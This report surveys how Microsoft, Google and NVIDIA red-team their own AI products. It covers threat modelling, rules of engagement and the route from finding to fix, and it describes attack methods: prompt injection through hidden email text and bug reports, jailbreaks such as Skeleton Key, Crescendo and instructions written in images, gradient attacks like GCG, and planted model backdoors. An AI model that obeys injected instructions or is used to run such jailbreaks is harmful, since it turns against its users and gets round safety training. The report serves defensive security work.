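# What AI developers' in-house red teams have published about testing their own products

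## What an in-house AI red team is, and which companies have published

An in-house AI red team is a group inside a company that attacks the company's AI products to learn how they fail. Its members act as a criminal after customer data, a teenager trying to make a chatbot swear, or an ordinary user whose question happens to cause a failure, and they report what they find to the people who can fix it. Such a group is called a product red team, and each of its engagements, from choosing a target to writing up the findings, is called an operation. Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA have published the fullest accounts of their red teams. Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, as papers, blog posts, conference slides and interviews with the people in charge.

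### From war games to language models

*Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, July 2023), Google's report on its AI red team, quotes the writer Micah Zenko, who traces the term "red team" to the early 1960s. The Pentagon was using war games and simulations developed by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to judge strategic decisions. A red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security people later used the same names for the team that breaks in (red) and the team that tries to notice and stop it (blue).

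Red teaming differs from penetration testing, although both involve breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Penetration testers usually look for as many exploitable holes as they can find in one agreed system in a limited time. A red team decides who the attacker is and what he wants, then uses whatever route achieves that goal, which may involve a careless employee and no software bug. The exercise also tests the defenders, known as the blue team. According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), Google's red teamers log everything they do and afterwards compare notes with the blue team on what it detected and missed.

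Google also distinguishes red teaming from what it calls adversarial testing. Fabian and Crisp describe red teaming as "end-to-end adversarial simulation", in which someone plays an attacker with a specific goal in a specific scenario. Adversarial testing is narrower and suits the individual parts of a system. With a language model, it often means looking for prompts that produce bad output, and Fabian and Crisp assign that job to the engineers who build the product. If a mail service uses a language model to catch phishing, an engineer who tries five hundred wordings to see which get past the filter is doing adversarial testing. A red team would play a gang that wants passwords, get one message past the filter, and then see whether a stolen login gives access to anything valuable and whether anyone at the company notices.

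Microsoft uses the term "AI red teaming" more broadly than Google does. In an August 2023 post, the company calls it "an umbrella term" that covers both break-ins and harmful output. Microsoft reports that its team has tested more than 100 products, and some of that testing may be work that Google would leave to product engineers and call something else.

Testers also have to try an attack on a language model more than once, because generative models vary their answers by design and one failure proves little. In conventional security testing, the same technique on the same input normally gives the same result. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security firm HackerOne describes attacks that might work once in 100 attempts, or 10 times, or 90.

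### Prompt injection, jailbreaks, retrieval and agents

Much of the field's vocabulary is based on the fact that large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the material they are supposed to work on. An application combines the developer's instructions with text from the user or other sources, and the model receives it all as a single run of text.

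Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application. Fabian and Crisp give the example of a student who uses an automatic grammar checker and adds to her sentence an instruction to mark it correct. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the text in content the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Fabian and Crisp's example is a phishing message with a paragraph in white lettering, invisible to the recipient, that tells the mail service's filter to classify the message as legitimate. The phisher doesn't need access to the filter. Microsoft calls the indirect form XPIA, for cross-prompt or cross-domain injection.

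A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a user who is refused a recipe for a poison asks for it again as dialogue in a thriller and gets it. Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in practice, since an attacker who has injected instructions may still need a jailbreak to get the model to follow them.

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, an application fetches documents and adds them to the model's prompt. For example, a staff assistant might look up the holiday policy in the company's files before it answers a question. This makes answers more accurate, but it also lets anyone who can edit one of those files add text to the model's prompt.

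An agent is a system in which a model calls tools and takes actions over several steps. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk from NVIDIA's team, uses the word for any application that feeds the model's output back to it as input or acts with authority delegated by the user. A typical case, from NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, is a coding assistant that reads a bug report, writes and tests a fix, pushes the patch and asks a human to review it. If an attacker slips an instruction into the bug report, the agent may act on it with the user's permissions, whereas a chatbot that read the same report could only give a bad answer.

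### Microsoft: one team for security and harm

Microsoft's AI red team dates from 2018, according to both its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, in a column for SC Media, and its main research paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). CSO Online reported that he launched it in 2019, but that date may come from his remark in the same interview about how he would have described his job that year. The 2018 date is safer because it comes directly from the founder and the company.

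At first the team consisted of cybersecurity specialists, gathered by Siva Kumar, who attacked machine-learning systems much as other red teams attacked servers and wrote up what they learned. In 2019 Microsoft listed the ways such systems fail, as it recalls in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). In 2020 it followed this with a catalogue of attacks, compiled with the research organisation MITRE and 11 other bodies, which has since grown into the public reference MITRE ATLAS.

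When OpenAI's GPT-4 arrived, the attacks the team had developed against older systems no longer worked, Siva Kumar told CSO Online, and his team had to rebuild its tools and rethink its job. Meanwhile, a second group at Microsoft, led by Forough Poursabzi, had been studying whether generative AI could hurt people, either through deliberate misuse or through flaws its makers had overlooked, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a Microsoft feature of July 2024. The two groups joined, and the enlarged team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. Its members spoke 17 languages between them. In 2026 Siva Kumar also mentioned a psychologist and a bioweapons specialist. The team's size is not public. Microsoft confirmed to El País, for *Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso* (2026), that more than 100 products had been tested,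 but gave no headcount.

Because of the merger, Microsoft's team tests the same product for both security compromises, such as stolen data, and what the company calls responsible-AI harm. This means harmful content or effects on people, and it can occur without an attacker. When the testers worked on Bing Chat, the search assistant that Microsoft built on GPT-4, they asked how a malicious user could subvert it and what it might produce for somebody using it normally. One of the characters they still play is, in Siva Kumar's phrase, "a teenager with a potty mouth". Microsoft keeps a separate red team for conventional security, though Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that agents are bringing the two teams closer together.

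Microsoft's testers also work at two levels. They may attack the base model, to learn early on what it can do and how people could misuse it, or the finished application, including its search functions, filters and hidden instructions. For Bing Chat, they tested the whole search experience, because a model that behaves well on its own can still fail once a developer connects it to other systems.

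Microsoft has published more general material than the other two. Besides the 2025 paper, with its eight lessons, it released PyRIT, an open-source toolkit for automated attacks, in 2024 and revised its catalogue of agent failures in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). Most recently, Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, announced an External Red Team Alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts.

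### Google: hackers paired with machine-learning specialists

Google made its dedicated AI Red Team public in July 2023, but both Google and Microsoft were red-teaming AI before that summer's announcements. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) described projects at both companies that typically lasted six weeks to three months. Some of the recommendations in the article, such as more representative training data, address unfairness rather than security.

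Google's conventional security red team is older than its AI red team and, by its own account, began more than a decade before the 2023 report. Daniel Fabian, who led both teams, explained the split in Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team* (2023). He said few people can both hack into a network and poison a model, so Google pairs people who can do one with people who can do the other. In his hypothetical example, the conventional team gets inside the company by compromising an employee's account, and the AI team then plants a backdoor in a model, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.

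Whether Google's AI Red Team tests for harm is less clear than in Microsoft's case. Google said in 2023 that the team's exercises can find security, privacy or abuse problems, depending on the product. But it listed "content abuse red teaming" as work done by its Trust and Safety department, which the AI Red Team draws on, and Fabian and Rosenblatt describe the same arrangement in 2026. The AI Red Team's stated mission is to think like the people who attack AI systems. Together, these statements suggest it is a security team that reports any harm it comes across, while the systematic search for harmful content happens elsewhere in the company.

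### NVIDIA: information security first

The chipmaker NVIDIA introduced its AI red team in a 2023 post. The team combines data scientists with offensive security professionals, who specialise in breaking into systems. They assess the company's machine-learning systems "from the perspective of information security". An assessment has four phases: reconnaissance, conventional technical vulnerabilities, vulnerabilities of the model itself, and "harm and abuse", which covers bias and misuse. NVIDIA suggests that an existing responsible-AI team could handle the last phase, but it prefers to keep all the skills in one team or in neighbouring ones.

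Since then, the team has published almost entirely on security. Richard Harang, the company's principal security architect for AI, presented a year of its work at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, says that he and his colleagues had helped to test and secure dozens of systems. In TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), he names insecure plugins and indirect prompt injection as two of the biggest problems. In October 2025 NVIDIA published advice drawn from assessments of products not yet in production, and the first danger it lists is running code that a model has written. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists 16 posts between December 2024 and July 2026, and none of their titles mentions harmful content. The team may still test for harm internally, but the page has little information about how.

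### The main publications, 2023 to 2026

CSO Online also counts Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies with dedicated AI red teams, but the longest series of documents about testing finished products comes from Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. The 2023 documents are still useful for definitions and for how the teams began, but they are poor guides to what testers worry about today. In 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt list the same six types of attack that Google did in 2023, from prompt attacks to model theft, but they rate prompt injection as far more dangerous than before because agents now handle sensitive data and take important actions in the same task.

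| Date | Publication | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | NVIDIA, introduction of its team | Who is on the team; the four phases of an assessment |
| July 2023 | Fabian and Crisp, Google | Six types of attack with invented examples; red teaming set apart from adversarial testing |
| August 2023 | Microsoft, best practices | The case for testing security and harm together, on the model and on the application |
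| August 2024 | Harang, NVIDIA | Conference slides on a year of attacks on LLM systems |
| January 2025 | Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft | Eight lessons from more than 100 products |
| April 2025 | Microsoft, agent taxonomy | First list of the ways agents fail, largely a forecast |
| August 2025 | Lynch and Harang, NVIDIA | Conference slides on attacking and securing agents, with demonstrations |
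| October 2025 | NVIDIA, practical advice | Common weaknesses in LLM applications before production |
| March 2026 | Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google | How the team builds scenarios; its rules of engagement |
| June 2026 | Microsoft, revised agent taxonomy | Seven new categories of failure after twelve months of operations |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA, agent security | Four failures that recurred in agents tested over six months |

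## How an assessment is scoped, staffed and run

Microsoft routinely tests its most prominent products. According to Siva Kumar in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, these include every flagship model on Azure OpenAI (the cloud service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models), every flagship Copilot (its brand of AI assistants) and every release of Phi, its own family of small language models. He also told El País that no high-risk AI system is released without an independent test. "Independent" here means that the testers did not build the product, though they work for the company that sells it.

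By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, so some operations must have covered more than one product. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* breaks the targets down into 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. In the three quarters or so that were not bare models, a developer had already connected the model to something else.

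Google's AI Red Team picks its exercises by watching newly published attack research and the places where Google is adding AI to its products, Fabian told Help Net Security. The team has to consider the two together because researchers often work under laboratory conditions. Fabian and Crisp point out that some published attacks don't work on a deployed product, while an attack that looks mild against an isolated model can be catastrophic once the model has access to sensitive data. Much of the team's work is adapting published attacks to real Google products and seeing what damage they do.

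### Microsoft's threat model

Before attacking anything, a red team needs a threat model, an account of what could go wrong, who might cause it and how. Microsoft's has five fields. The System is the whole model or application under test, and the Actor is the person the testers imitate. TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures) describe the attack itself. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as scouting the target. A technique is a method for getting through that stage, such as a jailbreak, and a procedure is the steps someone else would need to repeat it. The Weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the Impact is the result, such as stolen data or harmful text on a user's screen.

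Where possible, the testers match their tactics and techniques to entries in two public catalogues from MITRE, ATT&CK for attacks on ordinary computer systems and ATLAS for attacks on AI. One operation may involve several techniques, weaknesses and impacts, and a single weakness may need more than one repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that a shared scheme will help companies compare findings, but they warn that such frameworks are often too restrictive and invite other teams to take only the parts they need.

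Their own worked example is a copilot that summarises a user's email. The middle column of the table below follows that example, and the right-hand column adds a made-up case in which the same product fails without an attacker.

| Field | A scammer writes to the user | Nobody means any harm |
|---|---|---|
| System | A copilot, built on a large language model, that summarises email | The same copilot |
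| Actor | A scammer who can send the user a message | The user, who wants to catch up after a holiday |
| TTPs | Indirect prompt injection: the scammer hides instructions in an email, the user asks for a summary, and the copilot shows a malicious link | The user asks for a summary of a long thread |
| Weakness | The model struggles to distinguish the application's instructions from the text of the email | The model sometimes garbles a detail when it shortens a text |
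| Impact | Depends on the link: stolen data, or malware on the user's computer | The user pays the wrong amount or misses a deadline |

The rows follow the order of events, but Microsoft's testers plan from the bottom up. The first of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is to understand what a system can do and where people use it, and they advise starting with the Impact and then working out how an adversary could cause it. Suppose the testers fear malware on an employee's laptop. For an attack through the copilot to succeed, the copilot must display a link, the employee must click it, and the link must come from text the attacker controls, such as an email, which anybody can send. The testers can test these conditions by checking whether the copilot shows links from strangers, whether the application removes invisible text before the model reads the message, and whether a calendar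 invitation would work as well as an email. A tester who started with a favourite jailbreak might show that it works on the copilot without learning whether it could harm anyone.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that starting from impact makes useful findings more likely. They base this on experience and do not compare such operations with ones planned differently. The reasoning is still plausible, since a team with limited time will never try every technique on every product.

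Where people use a product matters as much as what it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues imagine the same language model used as a creative writing assistant and as a tool that summarises patient records. The second use is clearly more dangerous. A product far from the state of the art can also do harm. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, says in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that her team adapts each engagement to the product's access to systems and data and to how much people trust it. If the email copilot could also send messages, hidden instructions might make it forward the user's inbox to the scammer without anyone clicking anything. The testers would then plan backwards from that impact too.

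### Actors who mean no harm

In conventional red teaming, the actor is by definition an enemy. Microsoft's scheme also includes the typical chatbot user, because a language model can produce something harmful in response to an ordinary question. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when an attacker gets the same content. They don't explain why, but possible reasons are that innocent users have had no warning and that there are many more of them than attackers. They complain that most AI safety research nevertheless assumes that somebody is trying to break the system.

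When testers simulate an ordinary user instead of an attacker, they stop trying jailbreaks and use the product as a customer would. Westerhoff told El País that her team looks for what could go wrong at the extremes of the usage curve, both when people use a product as intended and when they don't. Her team then helps the product team reproduce those cases.

The idea behind the scheme suits this work better than its vocabulary does. In one operation, testers played a user in distress in conversations with a chatbot, and the write-up files the role-play under the tactic "Defense Evasion". The label doesn't harm the test itself, but it shows that Microsoft applied a scheme designed for break-ins to a different kind of failure.

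### Ruling tests out

Testers can also skip some tests when a model lacks the relevant capabilities. For example, base64 is a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models can often read it, so an attacker can encode a forbidden request in base64 and hope that the model decodes it and answers. A small model may not understand the encoding at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained" and say that testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste resources. Similarly, they say that a model with only a rudimentary grasp of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may not need an assessment for that risk.

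Their more surprising example comes from testing the Phi-3 series, where larger models were generally better at following users' instructions. Customers want that, but it may also make a model easier to jailbreak, since a jailbreak is itself an instruction. Siva Kumar goes further in his SC Media column, writing that larger models are easier to jailbreak because their training rewards them for doing as they are told, and that smaller ones are "surprisingly more immune". The paper's more cautious claim is better supported, because the observation comes from one family of models and neither text gives success rates by model size.

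Such exclusions also go out of date. Small models improve, and a product team may replace the model inside the email copilot without any visible change to the product. A test that was pointless last year may then be worth spending an afternoon on. Google's Fabian and Crisp similarly recommend that red teams use new techniques on products they have already tested, because the techniques might reveal weaknesses that nobody found the first time.

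### Starting from the attacker, as Google does

Google's testers begin by defining who the attacker is, what he can do and what he wants, and then work out how he would attack. Possible attackers include foreign governments, criminals, political hackers and malicious employees. For the email copilot, the attacker might be a criminal who wants a payroll login and can email anyone at the company but has no access to its systems. Another might be an employee with access to the model's training data.

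The attacker's limits help narrow what is tested, as the model's limits do at Microsoft. The stranger who sends emails can't tamper with training data, so that scenario excludes attacks that require it. Such an attack would be one of the more obvious things for the employee to try.

To keep the characters realistic, the team relies on Google's threat intelligence staff, who study what real attackers do, and on research from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. In 2023 Fabian told Help Net Security that intelligence on attacks against AI was "still a bit scarce", and that his team filled the gaps with its own judgement of what attackers might target next. In March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt still described real-world attacks on AI as rare, and gave this as a reason for having a red team, since defenders have no long record of breaches to learn from.

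Google's method is closer to Microsoft's than it first appears. An attacker's goal is an impact seen from the attacker's side, so a team that starts with a thief after payroll logins will soon ask the same questions about links and invisible text. The methods differ more when a failure involves no attacker. Google's scheme doesn't cover a user who misses a deadline because of a garbled summary, so the product's own engineers or other departments would have to find that failure. Microsoft's scheme covers it if somebody on the team thinks of it in advance. Neither company has published a trial of both methods on the same product, which would show how much each one misses.

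Google's team also has four stated goals. It assesses what simulated attacks would do to users and products and looks for ways to make both more resilient. It probes new AI-based systems for detecting and preventing attacks to see how an attacker might get around them. It uses the results to improve detection, which also gives the defenders practice at handling a real attack. And it raises awareness of the risks among developers and the people who decide how much to spend on security. Because much of this concerns the company's defences as well as the product, the team has to behave like a believable intruder from start to finish. If the simulated criminal gets his link into a summary, for example, the exercise should also show whether the security staff notice within minutes or not at all.

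### NVIDIA's framework

NVIDIA published its assessment framework in the 2023 post that introduced its red team. The framework is mainly a way to organize findings, and NVIDIA states that it "does not prescribe behaviors or processes". It is meant to let everyone who tests a machine-learning system record their findings in the same place, whatever their method, and to give the people responsible for the system a quick, complete overview. It also limits assessments to machine-learning systems, so that testers don't move into the rest of the company.

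NVIDIA wants its red team to find three kinds of risk. Technical risk means that a flaw lets somebody compromise a system. Reputational risk means that a model performs or behaves in a way that reflects badly on the company. Compliance risk means that the system breaks a rule, which may lead to fines or lost business. One event can involve all three, as when a technical flaw leads to a leak, the leak makes the news and the law requires the company to notify its customers.

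The bottom part covers the life of a model, from the first discussions through data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring to retirement. Each phase depends on the one before, so an intruder in one phase can probably affect the others. NVIDIA therefore recommends barriers between phases. In one of its examples, researchers may use pickle, a common model file format that can carry hidden code, during development, but must convert a model to a safer format before it goes into a product.

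NVIDIA divides an assessment into four phases: reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, and harm and abuse. The email copilot doesn't fit neatly into any one of them. NVIDIA's list of model vulnerabilities consists of older research topics such as poisoning and doesn't include prompt injection by name. The company treats prompt injection as a use case that cuts across the framework. Its example is an application that runs a model's output as program code, where checking the input would be one of several layers of defence. The copilot is similar, because the trouble lies partly in the model and partly in what the application does with the model's answer.

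The three kinds of risk at the top of NVIDIA's scheme are all losses to the company. If a customer loses her savings because of a link in the copilot's summary, that counts as a reputational or compliance problem for the firm, and her own loss belongs to the harm-and-abuse phase. In Microsoft's threat model, her loss is the Impact, and planning starts there. A company could make either scheme work, but a team that looks only at the top of NVIDIA's would be slow to notice harms that get no press coverage.

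NVIDIA also suggests scoping an assessment before any technical testing with a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible for a system talk through imaginary incidents. In one, a customer asks about personal data found in a training set that the company has already used to build several models. In another, somebody is scanning the internal network from the server that runs a language model. In a third, a model performs worse in some parts of the world than in others. For each incident, the group asks whether a technical flaw caused it, whether it affects the machine-learning process, who is responsible for the model and whether that person would know if someone had changed it. NVIDIA concedes that the scenarios are a little contrived, but they are useful because most involve several phases of the machine-learning process, and therefore several teams that may never have discussed the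 problem with each other.

### Who does the work

Once Google has a scenario, it pairs its AI specialists with the conventional red team where it can. The conventional team can carry out the break-in that an attack such as Fabian's planted backdoor needs. The pairing also makes the exercise more realistic, since a real intruder would use whichever route was easier, regardless of which department is responsible for it.

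The AI part of the job tends to go more slowly. Fabian told Help Net Security that conventional testers can usually start trying to exploit a possible flaw as soon as they spot it, whereas his AI specialists often have to do research first to turn a theoretical attack into one that works. Few realistic goals can be reached in a single step, so the team strings several attacks together. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a doctorate, and that the most valuable thing a tester brings is an attacker's way of thinking.

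NVIDIA prefers to keep all the skills in one team or in neighbouring ones. As a side benefit, its conventional red teamers now have their names on academic papers, and its data scientists have theirs on CVEs, the publicly numbered records of software flaws.

Microsoft has hired from the widest range of backgrounds, because its testers have to judge harm as well as find it. Besides the specialists already mentioned, the team includes military veterans and a person who has been in prison. According to Siva Kumar, 95% of the team speak more than one language. A native speaker can recognise an insult or a political provocation that an English speaker using a dictionary would miss.

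Even so, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team turned to subject-matter experts in several operations because neither the testers nor a language model could tell how dangerous an answer was. They name medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction as fields in which only such experts can judge reliably. In July 2026 Siva Kumar went further and wrote that no single internal team can fully replicate the expertise, languages and regional knowledge that some of the most serious risks demand. A report that mentions no medical harm is therefore weak evidence that there was none if nobody on the operation knew enough medicine to recognise bad advice.

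### Rules for attacking your own company

A red team attacks systems that people are using, so it needs limits that a real attacker wouldn't respect. Google has published its main ones. Its red teamers may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. They may not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone. They may never access real customer data, and if they find a flaw that would let them, they must take steps to avoid accessing it. To keep the exercise realistic, they set up synthetic accounts to attack, such as the inbox of an invented employee in the email case.

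The rules also require the detailed log that the red team later compares with the blue team's notes. The log protects the live systems and the red teamers, who can use it to show what they did and didn't touch if something breaks. The blue team can also use it to work out whether a suspicious login came from a colleague or a real intruder.

The rules confine the team to Alphabet's own machines, so it can't follow an attack into the outside services that many AI products depend on. If the email copilot passed messages to another company's translation service, Google's testers could examine the data it sent but couldn't attack the service itself.

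Fabian and Rosenblatt write that Google is also putting a lot of effort into using AI for its own red teaming, partly because real attackers use it too. This makes it harder to keep a test within its boundary. A human tester can read "Alphabet systems only" and stop there, but when a model does the hacking, the people running the test also have to make sure it can't reach anything outside those systems.

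Testing can harm the testers themselves, who have to read the harmful output they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material. They recommend mental health support and procedures that let operators step away when necessary, but don't describe the procedures. They say that Microsoft's team both draws on research into wellbeing and contributes to it.

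### From finding to repair

Microsoft's red team tests products before release and reports what it finds. Bullwinkel and colleagues define its task as only identifying risks, while the product teams have the resources to develop fixes. Westerhoff compares her team to an indicator light on a car's dashboard. The mechanics are the product developers and the platform security staff, who build defences that many products can share, and the full inspection is the job of colleagues who measure how often a failure occurs. Ray says a finding goes first to a measurement team, which judges how serious it is, and then to the groups that deal with it.

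The division helps because a separate team doesn't have the builders' reasons to believe that the product works. It also means that fixes depend on the product team's timetable. A red team can show that an email will put a malicious link into a summary, but it can't make the product team fix that before working on a new feature. Westerhoff says her testers try to give developers the underlying pattern as well as the single example, so that a repair will cover related attacks too.

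Google's testers send their results to the people who detect and respond to attacks, the owners of the targeted system and the company's leadership. They write up the results as attack narratives, which recount the break-in from start to finish. Fabian told Help Net Security that good stories bring more attention and more investment. The company also applies the lessons to other products that could benefit. When a problem has no simple fix, the red team works with Google's researchers to develop new fixes. In the meantime, ordinary precautions such as restricting access can often reduce the risk.

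### Can a red team stop a launch?

Siva Kumar of Microsoft told El País that if the company's red team identifies serious risks, the product does not launch until they are mitigated. Microsoft would not tell the newspaper whether it had ever held back a product, or which one. Siva Kumar's statement would fit either a red team with a veto or an executive who always follows the team's advice. Kathleen Sullivan, who hosts the Microsoft Research podcast, introduced Westerhoff as leading work that informs "C-suite decision-makers", meaning the company's top executives, and Bullwinkel and colleagues define the team's task as ending once it identifies the risk. On that evidence, the team's findings most likely weigh heavily in a decision that others make.

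Google's policy is similar but vaguer. "If we cannot launch a new feature safely, we don't launch it," Fabian said in 2023. He didn't say who decides what counts as safe or give an example of a feature the red team had stopped.

NVIDIA makes no such claim for its red team. The 2023 post describes the team as part of information security, with governance, risk and compliance at the top level of that work and standards that apply to everything an organisation owns. According to the post, a system should ideally fall short of these standards only if management has filed and approved an exception. On that description, a system can go ahead with a known fault if management has approved it.

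## Simple attacks on models and why testers prefer them

Once a red team knows what harm it is looking for, it needs an input that causes that harm. A tester can write the input by hand, for example by asking for a poison recipe as dialogue in a thriller, or a computer can calculate one from the model's internal workings. Microsoft's testers recommend trying handwritten attacks first, although academic researchers have put most of their effort into calculated ones.

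### How a gradient-based attack works

A gradient-based attack uses a model's derivatives to compute an input that makes the model give an output the attacker has chosen. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a post from January 2026, gives a small example using PaliGemma 2, a vision language model anyone can download. Such a model takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in words. NVIDIA gave it a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", and it answered "stop".

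Before answering, such a model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and in NVIDIA's set-up it always picked the word with the highest one. To change the answer, the attacker has to push the score for "go" above the score for "stop". NVIDIA wrote this goal as a loss, a number that the attack tries to make as small as possible:

loss = score("stop") − score("go")

For each pixel, the gradient of the loss shows how much the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attack changes the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the loss, limits the total change so that the picture still looks much the same, and repeats. After four steps "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. By the eighth step "go" was ahead by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 steps it led by 13.7 to 5.6, so the model answered "go" to a red light.

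Text is harder to attack with gradients than images are, because an attacker can't change a word by one per cent, as they can a pixel's brightness. The best-known method for text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), computes gradients for the numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) inside the model, then looks for real tokens close to the values it wants. It tries many replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*, GCG takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model in each, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries for a string that usually looks like gibberish.

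*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that trying more candidates at each GCG step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the places where a change would matter. The paper also describes an attacker who follows the same routine without gradients and picks the changes at random.

### What the attacker has to know

To compute a gradient directly, the attacker needs the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. NVIDIA's example also assumes that he has the full prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most commercial AI systems don't give outsiders that access. The scammer attacking the email copilot can send a message, but he can't see the model's parameters, the developer's hidden instructions or the scores the model gives each word, and he may never see the summary.

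Some services return the model's scores along with its text, so an attacker who can't inspect the model can still estimate a gradient by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the scores. He can also compute an attack on a model he has downloaded and hope that it works on the target. Both methods add work and uncertainty. A product built on a freely downloadable model is much easier to attack in these ways, though the attacker would still have to guess at the prompt and get past any filters around the model.

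### Microsoft's case for simple attacks

The second of Microsoft's eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones in their operations, and sometimes better. They add that gradient methods need a lot of computing power and that a model is usually only one part of a product. An attacker can often get further by combining several weaknesses, including some in the ordinary software around the model.

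Their main example is a test of a vision language model in which the testers played a hostile user who wanted help with something illegal. The model usually refused when they typed the request, but it often complied when they sent an image with the malicious instructions written on it. The testers attribute this to insufficient safety training, and the result suggests that what the model had learned about refusing typed requests carried over poorly to text in images. The attack requires only an image editor and access to the model's public interface, whereas NVIDIA's traffic-light attack requires full access to the model.

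For text, Bullwinkel and colleagues name two jailbreaks that work on a wide range of models. Skeleton Key asks the model to revise its own rules so that it answers everything and merely adds a warning to dangerous answers. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps over several turns. They also observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than computed suffixes, despite the attention researchers have given to GCG.

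Google's red team has a similar view. In 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt compared attacking AI with social engineering, which means talking people into things like handing over a password or opening a door. The comparison suits prompt injection well, since the phisher who hides a paragraph telling a mail filter to pass his message is trying to deceive the filter as he would a person.

Three claims about simple attacks tend to get mixed up: that they are often enough to break a product, that real attackers use them more than any other kind, and that they are the strongest attacks available. Microsoft's evidence best supports the first. If writing on an image gets past a model's refusals, the model has a serious weakness, whatever a cleverer attack might have achieved.

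The paper offers much less evidence on how effective simple attacks are. It gives no success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks on the same product, so readers can't check its claim that simple attacks are "sometimes better." Its observation about forums concerns popularity, and it gives no count. A handwritten jailbreak may also spread because it is easy to understand and adapt, even if it is no more effective.

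### Where the slogan comes from

Bullwinkel and colleagues sum up their lesson with the phrase "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". They credit it to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by six researchers from universities and companies, including Meta and Norton. The paper's three case studies cover Facebook's spam detection, a commercial phishing detector, and a contest in evading phishing detectors. None involves a chatbot, so applying the phrase to prompts is an extrapolation.

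At a research seminar in July 2022, participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". To check, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident in which anyone had used gradients. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its working phishing detector, which analysed web pages with deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing samples and left them for human experts to sort. Most looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. From the rest, the researchers took a small subset to study by hand, and released screenshots of 100 pages.

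Two researchers examined the 100 pages and tried to infer what each attacker had done to avoid detection. According to the counts reprinted in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, 13 had no visual logo, 12 used a different logo and 11 stretched the logo. Smaller groups added background patterns or masked part of the image. The counts add up to more than 100, so some pages used more than one trick. Apruzzese and colleagues say these techniques have been known for decades.

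The sample can't show whether the attackers meant to fool the detector. A blurry logo may be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted, so some of the 100 pages may have evaded it by accident.

The way the researchers obtained the pages also limits the result. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial detector sorts pages by its confidence that they imitate a known brand. It treats high-confidence pages as phishing and low-confidence pages as harmless. Pages in between reach the user but also join a queue for human analysts. If the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied worked in much the same way, a page that fooled it completely would never have joined the queue, so the sample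 could be missing a criminal with an excellent computed attack.

Simple tricks can also make an attack easier for people to notice. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most users easily recognised some of the pages as fakes, but the best-made ones fooled most participants, including IT experts. A logo blurry enough to confuse a detector may also make a customer suspicious, so an attacker who needs to fool both would have a reason to use subtler methods.

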